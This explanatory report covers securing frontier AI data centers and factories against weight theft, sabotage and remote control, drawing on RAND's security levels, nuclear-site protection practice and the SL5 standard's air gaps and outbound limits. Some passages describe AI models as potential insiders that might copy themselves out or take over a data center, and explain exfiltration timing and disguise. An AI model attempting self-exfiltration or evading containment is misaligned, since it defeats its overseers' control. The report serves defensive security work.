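# Protecting advanced AI data centers and factories from theft, sabotage and remote control

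## What is being protected, and from whom

The most capable AI systems, called frontier models, depend on a small number of very large industrial sites. Factories make the specialized chips, and data centers, which hold up to hundreds of thousands of these chips, train the models and then run them for customers. A third kind of site, still mostly a prospect, is a highly automated plant that is directed by AI systems and could switch between making almost any goods. Each of these facilities concentrates money and capability in one place, making it a fixed target for thieves, saboteurs and hostile governments.

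Protecting advanced AI data centers and factories draws on two older fields: computer security, which supplies most of the vocabulary, and the nuclear industry, which has decades of practice guarding sites too important for any country to lose. Neither field was developed to protect a facility whose most valuable product fits on a few hard drives.

### Three kinds of facility

According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest AI data center in operation in November 2026 was the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle. It could supply about 1,037 megawatts to its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch, a research institute, works from outside evidence and says about four in five of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the real figure for New Carlisle is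 probably between 740 and 1,450 megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

A frontier AI data center is hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers study these sites using satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and where they don't know the number of chips, they infer the power from the visible cooling equipment. An intelligence agency can do the same with this public material. Smaller sites, especially those under 100 megawatts, escape notice more easily, so an owner could gain some secrecy by splitting the work up. Moving a site is even harder than hiding it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, these sites cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Trucks could carry the chips away, but the chips would then need another building with a city's worth of electricity and cooling.

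A chip factory is, if anything, harder to move than a data center. It needs clean rooms, floors that barely vibrate, very pure water and machines that take specialists months to install and tune. No one has yet built a complete general-purpose automated factory, so any claim about one is partly a guess. It would still need power, deliveries of raw materials and shipments of products, all of which would be visible from the road and from orbit.

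### What an attacker may want

Computer security classifies harms by which of three properties they damage. *Confidentiality* means that only authorized people can read or copy something, and a spy violates it by copying a trained model. *Integrity* means that data, software and products are what their owner believes them to be, and a saboteur violates it by slipping altered examples into the training data. *Availability* means that the system works when its owner needs it, and the strikes on data centers in March 2026 were attacks on this property.

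Confidentiality in an AI facility covers two targets of theft, the trained model's weights and research secrets, meaning the methods that make the next model better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody can lock such secrets in one place, because they sit in source code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can be enough to pass one on. A third target is hardware, which can mean the chips themselves or their designs. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a conference talk by the co-leader of an industry task force on AI security, gives the example of an engineer who left Google with more than 500 documents about chip design.

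Other attackers may want to sabotage the product subtly, by hiding a flaw in a model or making a batch of chips fail early, or to stop the work. Thiergart expects this motive to grow as AI systems take over more of AI research, because a rival who is level or slightly behind could then gain more from slowing the leader than from copying it. This forecast assumes that a short delay at the right moment could become permanent.

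The last thing to protect is control of the whole facility. An attacker whose orders the machines obey could copy or corrupt the facility's data, halt its work, or use it for their own purposes. In a data center, that would mean running models for the attacker. Losing control of a general-purpose factory would be worse, because the attacker could choose what it makes.

The possible attackers range from amateurs to states. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. It names China and Russia as the adversaries most likely to be tempted to steal from these sites or sabotage them. Some attackers are insiders, who misuse legitimate access. Thiergart argues that security teams should count the AI models themselves as a new type of insider, since a model might try to copy itself elsewhere or take over the data center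 that runs it. She does not think any containment could permanently hold an intelligence far beyond human level, though it could delay its escape.

### Model weights

A modern AI model consists of an architecture, which is a fixed arrangement of simple mathematical operations, and a huge collection of numbers that set how strongly each part acts on the next. Training starts with useless numbers and adjusts them, using enormous quantities of data, until the model's outputs become good. The resulting numbers, called weights, contain everything the model has learned.

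Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, the leading models of that period. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief who has the weights doesn't need to collect data, do the research or pay for training. The thief needs only the model's architecture, which may be possible to work out from the weights, and enough chips to run the model.

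The size of a frontier model's weights helps the defender. They take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or read them out over the phone, and a transfer that large is easier to detect than the leak of an idea. That is why RAND's researchers chose weights as the first thing to defend.

The owner of an AI model cannot recall a stolen copy. A company that serves a model from its own machines can ban an abusive customer, fix a fault or withdraw the model, but it can do none of this to a copy on someone else's machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains that when developers release a model on purpose, websites can later delete the files, which stops casual users, but anyone who has stored a copy can keep it or post it again. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A stolen model would carry the same risks,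 and the thief would have no reputation or customers to lose.

RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the best models of its day leaked irretrievably. It cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in early 2024.

### RAND's five security levels

Calling a system "secure" means little without specifying the attacker. The RAND study proposed five Security Levels, each defined by the kind of attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

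| Level | Attacker | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced ones who attack everyone at once without a target |
| SL2 | Professionals on the lookout for an easy opening | Skilled individuals; capable groups that spend only moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
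| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations of a kind they can mount more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

The levels are cumulative. RAND listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to military takeover, and asked experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how feasible each was for each class of attacker. Eight came out as likely beyond the first three classes but within reach of states, which is why moving from SL3 to SL4 is so expensive. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker. For SL5, the standard is only that someone could plausibly make that claim about the system, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet build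 one.

The experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones, so SL4 and SL5 are informed guesses. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would hold against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

RAND's scale also covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights, not integrity or availability, so a data center could in principle deserve a high rating and still shut down if someone cut its cooling.

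Even so, later work has kept the vocabulary. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a 2026 attempt to specify what the top level requires, credits RAND with the term. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, also at RAND, created a matching scale of five "insight security levels" for research secrets.

### Where the companies stand

Nobody has published an audited rating of any AI company on this scale. The closest substitute is Thiergart's personal estimate from May 2025 that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, a few of the most advanced had perhaps begun on parts of SL4, and some were well below these levels. She said that no public document supported this estimate. Several months later, Bengio and colleagues found a similar spread in what companies promise. Some developers had committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, which is effectively SL3, while others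 had made no public security commitment. IAPS concluded that the new data centers were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

Those judgments are aging, and the incidents of 2026 provide more recent but rougher evidence. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026), which relays *Washington Post* reporting, describes two break-ins by outside security researchers. In July, three people from a firm called Hacktron AI got into OpenAI's systems in under 72 hours and reached an internal code repository, spending less than $3,000 on AI usage. In the second case, which the *Post* reported in October, a start-up called Cathedral took less than 12 hours to reach salaries, meeting transcripts and internal messages at Anthropic through flaws in sales and personnel software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

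Anthropic says that Cathedral never reached its code, its customers' conversations or its model weights, and that it cut off Cathedral's access the same day. Both companies have a commercial interest in their accounts, since a frightening report helps Cathedral, a security company, attract customers, and Anthropic has every reason to stress what stayed safe. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the *Post*, thought that Cathedral had found something big and that Anthropic could have done much better.

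Infobae describes each AI company as two, a vault that holds the model and an ordinary office around it, and concludes that the vault held. That is fair for the weights, though nothing in the account suggests that either team seriously tried to break into the vault. It is too generous about research secrets, since code repositories, meeting transcripts and staff messages are exactly where Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say those secrets are kept. RAND ranked attackers by their people and resources, and a team of three with a few thousand dollars' worth of AI assistance would sit near the bottom. If such teams can now get this far, a security rating against "professional opportunistic" attackers has to require stronger defenses than it did in 2024.

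### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. In mid-November 2026, there still appears to have been no such theft from the companies that build frontier models, but this has become doubtful for the industry as a whole.

The doubt comes from two breaches in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the intruders in the second breach accessed datasets and "other AI-related data", which could mean almost anything. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), a Ukrainian agency's summary of a Bloomberg story, reports that in some cases the attackers accessed partially created AI models, though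 it ties this to the first breach. An unfinished model normally includes weights. But access doesn't prove that the attackers copied anything, and because Fireworks hosts other firms' work, the models may well be customized versions of ones that anybody can download.

The lack of recorded cases at frontier AI companies is less reassuring than it sounds. State intruders often stay hidden for years, and many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. IAPS notes that most companies had no duty to report incidents, and that OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone.

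Someone can also take much of a model's value without accessing its weights. In distillation, they put many questions to the model and train another on the answers. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China's Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning* reports OpenAI's claim that a distillation campaign began in July 2026 and that its core group had links to the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. OpenAI itself says the operators did not break into any database. RAND had listed distillation among its 38 methods, so whether frontier models have already been "stolen" depends partly on how the word is defined. Physical security at a data center would not have stopped this copying, because it was done through the same access that customers use.

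### Theft, sabotage and control from afar

In a theft, copied information leaves the site. The facility keeps running and the owner still has the original, so the loss may go unnoticed until someone else uses the copy. Defenses against theft monitor and limit the ways information can leave.

A saboteur wants the facility to produce less, or to produce something faulty. The attack may be secret, through software, components and cooling systems, or open, with drones and missiles. Because neither kind requires taking anything out of the facility, a site that blocked all outgoing data would still be exposed to both.

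A facility can be controlled remotely without any files being stolen or machines broken, and while it still works as designed. Whoever controls it may be an intruder, but may equally be a supplier, an owner or a government that built the control channel openly, perhaps so that a dangerous facility could be stopped. Guards and firewalls are meant to keep unauthorized people out, so they offer little protection against a party that already holds valid credentials.

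## How nuclear sites are protected, and how well it works

Nuclear sites have had to guard against theft and sabotage for decades. An attacker could melt a power reactor's fuel and spread radiation by wrecking its cooling systems, or steal enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium from a fuel plant to have the hardest part of a bomb to obtain. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the civilian sites and sets their security rules in federal regulations (10 CFR Part 73). The Energy Department runs the weapons sites and secures them under its own orders, using much the same methods.

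The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly recommends that each country decide which attackers its sites must withstand, and protect each material in proportion to the harm its loss could do. This is advice to governments, so the owner of an American plant is bound by Part 73 and not by the IAEA.

### The design basis threat

Guards cannot prepare for every conceivable attacker, so the government describes the attackers a site must be able to defeat. This description, called the design basis threat, covers the attackers' characteristics, equipment, methods and tactics, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*. Every nuclear power plant must defend against radiological sabotage, meaning damage that releases radiation. Two fuel plants, in Lynchburg, Virginia, and Erwin, Tennessee, handle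 material that could be used in a weapon and must also defend against theft.

Part 73 publicly outlines the design basis threat. The attackers are well trained and willing to die. They can split into several teams, may have help from an insider, and may bring a vehicle bomb or attack the site's computers. Their number and exact weapons are secret. Because a design basis threat lists what attackers bring, it is easier to build a wall or hire a guard force against than RAND's security levels, which rank attackers by who they are.

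The design basis threat also limits what owners must defend against. It focuses on attackers who don't work for a state, and a separate NRC rule from the 1960s exempts owners from building defenses against an enemy government. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists who has campaigned for stronger reactor security for more than two decades, criticizes these limits in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). He writes that the NRC assumed a larger attacking force after the 2001 attacks but never required defenses against jets or drones, and that the industry fought the added cost throughout.

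The design basis threat is partly a forecast of what attackers can do and partly a decision about what a private company should have to pay for. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff come close to acknowledging this in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), which calls for test scenarios that are hard yet "reasonable for a private security force to defend against". A site can therefore fully meet its design basis threat and still be unable to stop a stronger attacker.

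### Detect, delay, respond

A protected site has to detect intruders, delay them and respond to them. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which designs nuclear weapons, says it uses cameras, sensors and alarms to detect intruders, and fences, concertina wire and concrete vehicle barriers to delay them. It relies on guards and their tactics to respond. Some sites add remotely operated weapons, which a guard aims and fires from a protected room.

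The NRC divides the work a little more finely, into detecting, assessing, interdicting and neutralizing. Assessment deserves to be a separate step because a fence sensor detects only that something shook the fence. A person has to look at a camera image or walk over to find out whether it was an intruder, a deer or the wind.

These functions work only in the right order. A thick wall outside the first sensor gives the guards no extra time, because an intruder can cut through it undetected. An alarm at the vault door is useless if the guards need ten minutes to get there and the intruder needs two to finish. A detection therefore counts only if the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to respond. The guards' response time includes checking the alarm, passing on the message, traveling and taking up positions.

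### Calculating effectiveness

Security engineers turn this rule into a number:

effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralization

Interruption means that enough guards reach the attackers before the attack is complete. Neutralization means that the guards then kill, capture or drive off the attackers.

Suppose an invented site has two sensors. The outer one detects an intruder with probability 0.9, and the intruder still needs 8 minutes after passing it. The inner one detects with probability 0.8 and leaves 6 minutes. If the guards are 5 minutes away, either alarm gives them enough time, so the intruder goes uninterrupted only if both sensors fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. The probability of interruption is therefore 0.98. If the guards win 85 percent of the fights they reach in time, effectiveness is 0.98 × 0.85, or about 0.83.

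If the guards are 7 minutes away instead, the inner sensor still works as well as before, but its alarm comes a minute too late. Only the outer sensor gives the guards enough time to respond, so the probability of interruption falls to 0.9 and effectiveness falls to about 0.77.

Some further changes to the same site show where money would help:

| Invented site | Interruption | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
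| Guards 5 minutes away | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Guards 7 minutes away | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Guards 7 minutes away, inner sensor made perfect | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Guards 7 minutes away, new barrier inside both sensors adds 2 minutes | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Guards 5 minutes away, but they dismiss half of all real alarms | 0.67 | 0.57 |

The perfect sensor is a waste of money because it detects the intruder too late. A modest barrier in the right place fully makes up for the slower guards. The last row has by far the worst result because the assessment of alarms has failed, even though its sensors, walls and guards are as good as those in the first row.

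The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently. If there is a 5 percent chance that a shared fault, such as a dead power supply, has disabled both, effectiveness in the first row drops from 0.83 to 0.79. The calculation also covers only one route. An intelligent attacker looks for the weakest route, so a site's protection is only as effective as it is on that route.

The probability of neutralization is the least certain number, because real assaults on nuclear sites are far too rare to provide statistics. Livermore estimates it with "digital twins", computer models of its buildings in which simulated attackers face simulated guards. It then tests the actual equipment and people to check the models' inputs.

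### Force-on-force exercises

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) most demanding check is the force-on-force exercise, a mock armed assault on a working plant. Each site gets a force-on-force inspection every three years. *Additional Background on NRC's Force-on-Force Program* describes the procedure used up to 2025, which took two weeks on site with a gap between them.

In the first week, inspectors toured the plant, studied where its defenders would stand, and played out attacks on a model of the site. With advice from serving members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at the weaknesses they thought they had found. Between the two weeks, the mock attackers rehearsed, and plant staff prepared the controllers' script and could object to anything they considered unrealistic or beyond the design basis threat. In the second week, the mock attackers staged the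 attack using blank ammunition and laser equipment that registers hits. A second shift of guards fought them while the regular shift kept protecting the plant.

The attackers try to "destroy" a complete target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or uncover the spent fuel. At the two fuel plants, the attackers may also try to steal material.

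In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission carried out 33 exercises during 18 inspections, 17 of them at power plants. The defense was effective in 30 exercises, marginal in 1 and ineffective in 2. A marginal result means the defenders lost part of the target set, but not all of it, before they stopped the attackers. Bad weather and a government shutdown prevented three more exercises.

Results were similar in other recent years. For 2023, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* lists 35 exercises, of which 33 were effective, 1 was ineffective and 1 had such serious problems with the exercise itself that inspectors could not judge the result. From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with no more than two in any year.

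This is a large improvement on the 1990s. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and Lyman reports that defenders at 27 of those tested failed to prevent a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The comparison is loose because both the tests and the assumed attackers have changed since. But easier tests alone are unlikely to explain a fall from nearly half of plants to the 5 to 10 percent that Lyman now estimates. Lyman, who is not inclined to praise the industry, agrees that security improved significantly.

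NRC staff write that the exercises also continue to expose weaknesses that are not readily visible in a plant's security plans, even at plants that have been through several rounds. In some cases, inspectors saw guards moving in ways that risked shooting each other.

### What a mock attack cannot show

Each plant has only two exercises every three years, so the NRC's results provide little evidence about any one plant and better evidence about the whole fleet. If the invented site above had a true effectiveness of 0.83, it would still win both of its exercises about 69 percent of the time.

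The defenders also know roughly when the mock attack is coming, which they would not if real intruders chose the time. They can repair cameras and make sure everyone is rested, so the exercise measures the plant's security near its best.

The exercises are also not fully realistic. Controllers sometimes have to stop them for safety, explosives are simulated, and some tactics are so hard to imitate that the results mean little. NRC staff give the example of attackers using narrow openings that cross the security boundary. In 2026 they planned to stop testing such tactics in live exercises and assess them by other means. The exercises also do not test anything beyond the design basis threat, so 30 effective defenses out of 33 is not evidence that sites could withstand an attack from the air or by a foreign army.

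### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stores highly enriched uranium and uses it to make parts for American nuclear weapons. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through its fences and reached the building that holds the uranium. They painted slogans, splashed human blood on the walls and hammered at the concrete. They did not get inside and had no plan to steal anything.

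The sensors detected the three activists as they cut the fences, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that almost everything after the alarm went wrong. A camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. False alarms were so common that an alarm was weak evidence of an intruder. Guards who heard the activists hammering thought it was maintenance work. The first officer to arrive did not treat the activists as a threat until they approached him to surrender, and he was then slow to secure them.

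Much of this stemmed from poor maintenance. When security equipment fails, a site is supposed to take what regulators call compensatory measures until the equipment is repaired. At the sites it regulates, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2026) requires these measures to provide equivalent protection, for example through extra armed guards. At Y-12, an Energy Department site, such measures had become a substitute for repairs. Sending an officer to check each alarm is a reasonable way to cover for a broken camera for a day or two, but after six months of false alarms, the officer expects to find nothing.

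Y-12 had paid for sensors and barriers that scored very well in the formula, but had let the probability that anyone would act on an alarm fall unnoticed. The inspector general also faulted the contractors' management and the federal officials above them, who had missed the warning signs. Y-12 had one of the strongest guard forces in the country, but if the three activists had been armed attackers, they would have had a head start on it.

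### Insiders

Most of this calculation does not apply to an employee with a valid badge, because the sensors do not flag him as an intruder and the barriers open for him. Nuclear sites rely on three other kinds of protection against insiders.

Before anyone may walk unescorted through a nuclear power plant, the owner has to verify the person's identity, check their criminal and credit history and arrange a psychological assessment. After that, workers face random drug and alcohol tests, supervisors watch for changes in behavior, and colleagues have a duty to report anything worrying. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission judges in a proposed rule, *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), that repeated credit checks add little and that criminal-record updates and the observation of behavior reveal more. That seems plausible, though all these methods work best on people who show signs of trouble,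 and a calm, well-paid spy may not show any.

The two-person rule requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone works with the most sensitive material. Each must be able to see what the other is doing and know enough to recognize an improper action. A thief then needs an accomplice and risks exposure by approaching one. The rule fails if the two conspire, or if they get used to each other and stop watching.

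Material accounting checks whether any nuclear material is missing. A plant adds what it received to its starting stock, subtracts what it shipped, and compares the result with what it measures on site. Suppose a fuel plant starts with 500.0 kilograms of uranium-235, receives 200.0 and ships 180.0. It should have 520.0 kilograms left, but weighing and chemical testing show only 519.6. The 0.4-kilogram difference could come from residue in the pipes, measurement error or theft. If the typical measurement error is 0.3 kilograms, a gap of this size does not prove that any uranium is missing.

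A patient thief could try to hide small thefts within that error. The strictest American rules begin at 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and a thief who took 0.4 kilograms per accounting period would reach that amount in 13 periods. But the thefts would add up faster than the random errors, which partly cancel out. Over 13 periods, independent errors of 0.3 kilograms would typically add up to about 1.1 kilograms, against 5.2 stolen, and the accountants would see a trend long before the thief had 5 kilograms. Fuel is easier to track at a reactor, because it comes in numbered assemblies that inspectors can count.

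Accounting therefore deters slow theft but detects quick theft only after it has happened. It also depends on stolen uranium being missing from the inventory, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place.

### The 2026 changes to US oversight

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its security rules to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks". Changes followed both to how the agency inspects plants and to the rules that plants must meet.

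NRC staff proposed to the five commissioners on February 3, 2026, in SECY-26-0015, that two new security inspection procedures replace 8 of the existing 11. This would cut direct inspection from about 287 hours per site per year to between 149 and 170. Cybersecurity inspections would take place every three years instead of every two. Staff also proposed ending the three-year cycle for material accounting inspections, because plants had performed well for ten years, and inspecting only when certain activities with nuclear material required it.

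The staff proposed holding two mock attacks in a single visit. The plant could write the detailed scenario itself, but the NRC would choose the targets and attacker capabilities and would have to approve the result. The NRC would stop using the labels "effective" and "ineffective", and losing an exercise would no longer count as a violation in itself. Separately, the staff planned to adopt an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many of the design basis threat's features a scenario could combine.

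The Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had reasons beyond the president's order. They thought existing inspections spent too much time on compliance with individual requirements and too little on what matters most for security. They also argued that time-outs and simulations can distort an exercise, and that the labels had created a "win or lose" mindset, with plants disputing scenarios instead of learning from them. Their case on cybersecurity is weaker. Staff said compliance had improved, and cybersecurity findings did fall from 94 in 2023 to 41 in 2025, but those 41 were still two-thirds of all security findings at power plants.

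The staff also listed drawbacks. The quality of scenarios might vary from plant to plant. People might doubt that a test was independent if the plant had helped design it, or think that owners had less reason to correct their failures.

The commissioners went further than their staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Staff Requirements* (2026), dated April 2, approved most of the package but kept one NRC-run exercise per inspection and had the NRC observe another run by the plant. After the 2026–2028 cycle, the NRC is to stop running exercises and only observe one run by the owner. The staff must present a plan for the change by June 2028. If security declines markedly in the meantime, the NRC is supposed to adjust its oversight promptly.

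Four days later, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compared the future exercises to professional wrestling, objecting mainly to the conflict of interest. Since 2005 the law has required the Commission to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest that could affect the result. Lyman calls the decision "legally dubious" and points out that the staff had not offered the commissioners this option. The dispute is over whether the Commission is still conducting an evaluation when it watches a plant test itself.

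The mock attackers were already not fully independent of the industry, because the Nuclear Energy Institute, its lobby group, administers one of the two teams and two power companies administer the other. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission names three safeguards in its own exercises: inspectors and special-forces advisers supervise the attacking team, the exercises use standard laser equipment, and the agency writes the scenarios. None of these applies when the agency observes an exercise that the plant runs.

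In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that two members of the Y-12 guard force had seen computer simulations of the attack scenarios before a 2003 test. The defenders did so well that the site's federal manager became suspicious. A plant that writes, stages and judges its own exercise will need very good controls, since this could happen even in a government test at a weapons site.

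Staff expected that, without the labels, the annual report to Congress would no longer give formal outcomes, so the count of 30, 1 and 2 for 2025 may be one of the last that the public sees. The staff are right that a bad simulation can produce a misleading failure, but they could have published the failure with an explanation. Without a yearly count, it will be harder for outsiders to notice the decline that is supposed to trigger more oversight.

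The second set of changes, a rule the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed in June 2026, concerns the defenses themselves. Power plants now need at least ten armed responders. The rule would drop this minimum and let each owner decide how many it needs to defeat the design basis threat. With the NRC's prior approval, a plant could rely entirely on police or other outside armed responders. Owners would hold two tactical drills a year instead of four, and each guard would have to take part in a full force-on-force exercise every three years instead of every year.

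The proposal would also change what plants must prevent. They now have to prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of spent fuel, but could choose instead to prevent a release of radiation above set dose limits. Ho Nieh, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), argues in *NRC Proposes Major Modernization of Nuclear Security Requirements* (2026) that the old rules reflect past threats and technologies. His argument has some force because some new reactor designs have no conventional core and might release little radiation even after a successful attack. The NRC expects the rule, which would also relax drug testing and other requirements, to save industry and government about $45 million to $52 million a year.

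The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that attackers could then cause a release worse than that of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island without the guards failing in their duty. It also considers local police a poor substitute for a trained force on site, because they have other calls to answer and less suitable training. The formula supports the second point for existing plants. Unless the police are already close by, attackers must be detected farther from their target to give the police time to arrive, and some existing sensors would detect them too late. Police could still arrive in time at a reactor designed to delay attackers for very long. The group welcomes one part of the proposal, tighter protection against the theft of certain more highly enriched fuels that many small reactors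 would use.

The comment period closed on July 27, 2026, and the rule was apparently not yet final in October. That month, the NRC described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as its first major change to reactor regulations under the president's order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

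## Keeping models and research from being stolen

Thieves can try to copy a model's weights from another continent, so guards and fences, which help against thieves who come to the site, are not enough. The defender has to control every path by which data can leave the building, including the network, the staff, the hardware and the faint radio signals that computers give off.

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a detailed plan for keeping models and research from being stolen. A non-profit task force released version 0.1 in March 2026, and about 100 specialists from AI companies, government and data center operators worked on the technical side. The standard adds to a general catalog of security controls from NIST, the US government's standards institute. NIST released its own draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) in July.

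Version 0.1 covers only what takes years to prepare, mainly buildings, chips and vetted staff. The aim is that by 2028 or 2029 a company could activate the full protection within six months of deciding to. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the industry is otherwise unlikely to reach this level of protection before AI systems can automate AI research.

### The assumed attacker

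The standard assumes the attacker that defines SL5 on RAND's scale. This is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years with up to $1 billion and access that a government has built up over decades. It could combine bribing an employee, tampering with a server before delivery and tapping a cable. No single defense is likely to stop such an attacker, so some of the measures are meant to work after others have failed.

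The task force's main intended user is a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research. The task force expects such a company to gain more from using its best model in-house than from selling access to it. Much of the design depends on this, because a company can keep a model on a closed network if it mostly uses the model itself, but not if millions of customers need to reach it.

Version 0.1 has no measures specifically for a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. But if such a model tried to copy itself out, it would face most of the same barriers as a spy.

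### The air gap and the weight enclaves

The outer layer is an air gap. Researchers develop, train and use models on a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. An attacker abroad can't log in remotely, and needs an insider, a tampered device or a visit to the site. A strong state could use any of these, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list digital access to air-gapped networks as an attack method. But each route takes more effort and leaves more traces than a remote break-in.

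The air gap slows research because programmers constantly look things up online, download other people's code and call outside services. Anything brought in from outside first has to wait in a physically separate staging area for screening.

The closed network may cover several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco. Traffic between them passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's product doesn't expose the traffic.

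The standard sets aside weight enclaves inside this network. Each enclave occupies a single facility and holds the protected weights and every machine that needs direct access to them, whether to train a model, run it, fine-tune it or study its internals. The machines block all software by default and run a program only after it has passed testing and received a digital signature, a code that lets a machine check who approved the program and whether anyone has changed it since. An intruder who has reached the wider network, or a malicious researcher, therefore can't just start a program that copies the weights.

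This is probably the most burdensome rule for researchers, because it bans interactive coding inside the enclave. People who work on AI models usually write a few lines, look at the result and change something. If testing and signing each change took an hour, a researcher who tries thirty small changes in a day, each depending on the last, could try only eight. The rule would most hinder researchers who study what happens inside a model, because their work is exploratory and requires the weights.

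The task force eases the problem by letting other work continue outside the enclaves. An AI model in an enclave can write code for an experiment and send it to the wider closed network, where it runs in a confined environment without full human review. Work on less sensitive models can also stay outside. Much ordinary research could then continue at roughly its usual pace, apart from the lack of internet access.

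### The outbound limit

An enclave has to let some data out, or nobody could use the model. The standard requires hardware at the boundary that limits how fast data can leave, whatever the software does. This works because the weights are much larger than the answers researchers need. Where they aren't, the company needs other controls.

Version 0.1 gives no figure for the cap, but the arithmetic is simple:

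time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ outbound limit

If a model's weights take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, copying them at 10 megabits per second takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. At 1 megabit per second, it takes 185 days.

The same cap limits legitimate use. If each token takes 2 bytes (16 bits), a service that sends one million tokens per second needs 16 megabits per second.

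| Outbound limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Tokens the site can send per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 62,500 |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 625,000 |
| 16 megabits per second | 11.6 days | 1 million |
| 1.6 gigabits per second | 2.8 hours | 100 million |

A research site could probably operate under the cap in one of the first two rows, because its AI systems do most of their reading and writing inside the enclave. The company can cut the traffic further by sending out only final results, without the model's intermediate reasoning. A large public service would be nearer the bottom row, where the cap hardly slows a thief.

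The difference is starker if the thief disguises the stolen data as normal outgoing traffic. If the stolen data made up 1 percent of that traffic, copying the weights would take about five years on a full 10-megabit link, but less than 12 days on a 1.6-gigabit link. On the faster link, defenders would also have to find the stolen data among the answers to an enormous number of customers.

The cap prevents theft only until the copying finishes, although the task force describes it as working even if nobody notices the attempt. Copying takes 18.5 days at a 10-megabit limit, and state intruders often stay hidden for far longer, so without monitoring the limit could only delay the loss. A thief might also accept a slightly worse copy that stores each number in a quarter of the space, which cuts the time to under five days. The company therefore has to set its limit based on the smallest copy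 worth stealing.

If the limit makes copying a model take 185 days, it offers more protection by itself, since a newer model may have overtaken the stolen one before the copy is complete. Even so, the limit mainly gives someone time to respond to an alarm, as a thick wall does at a nuclear plant.

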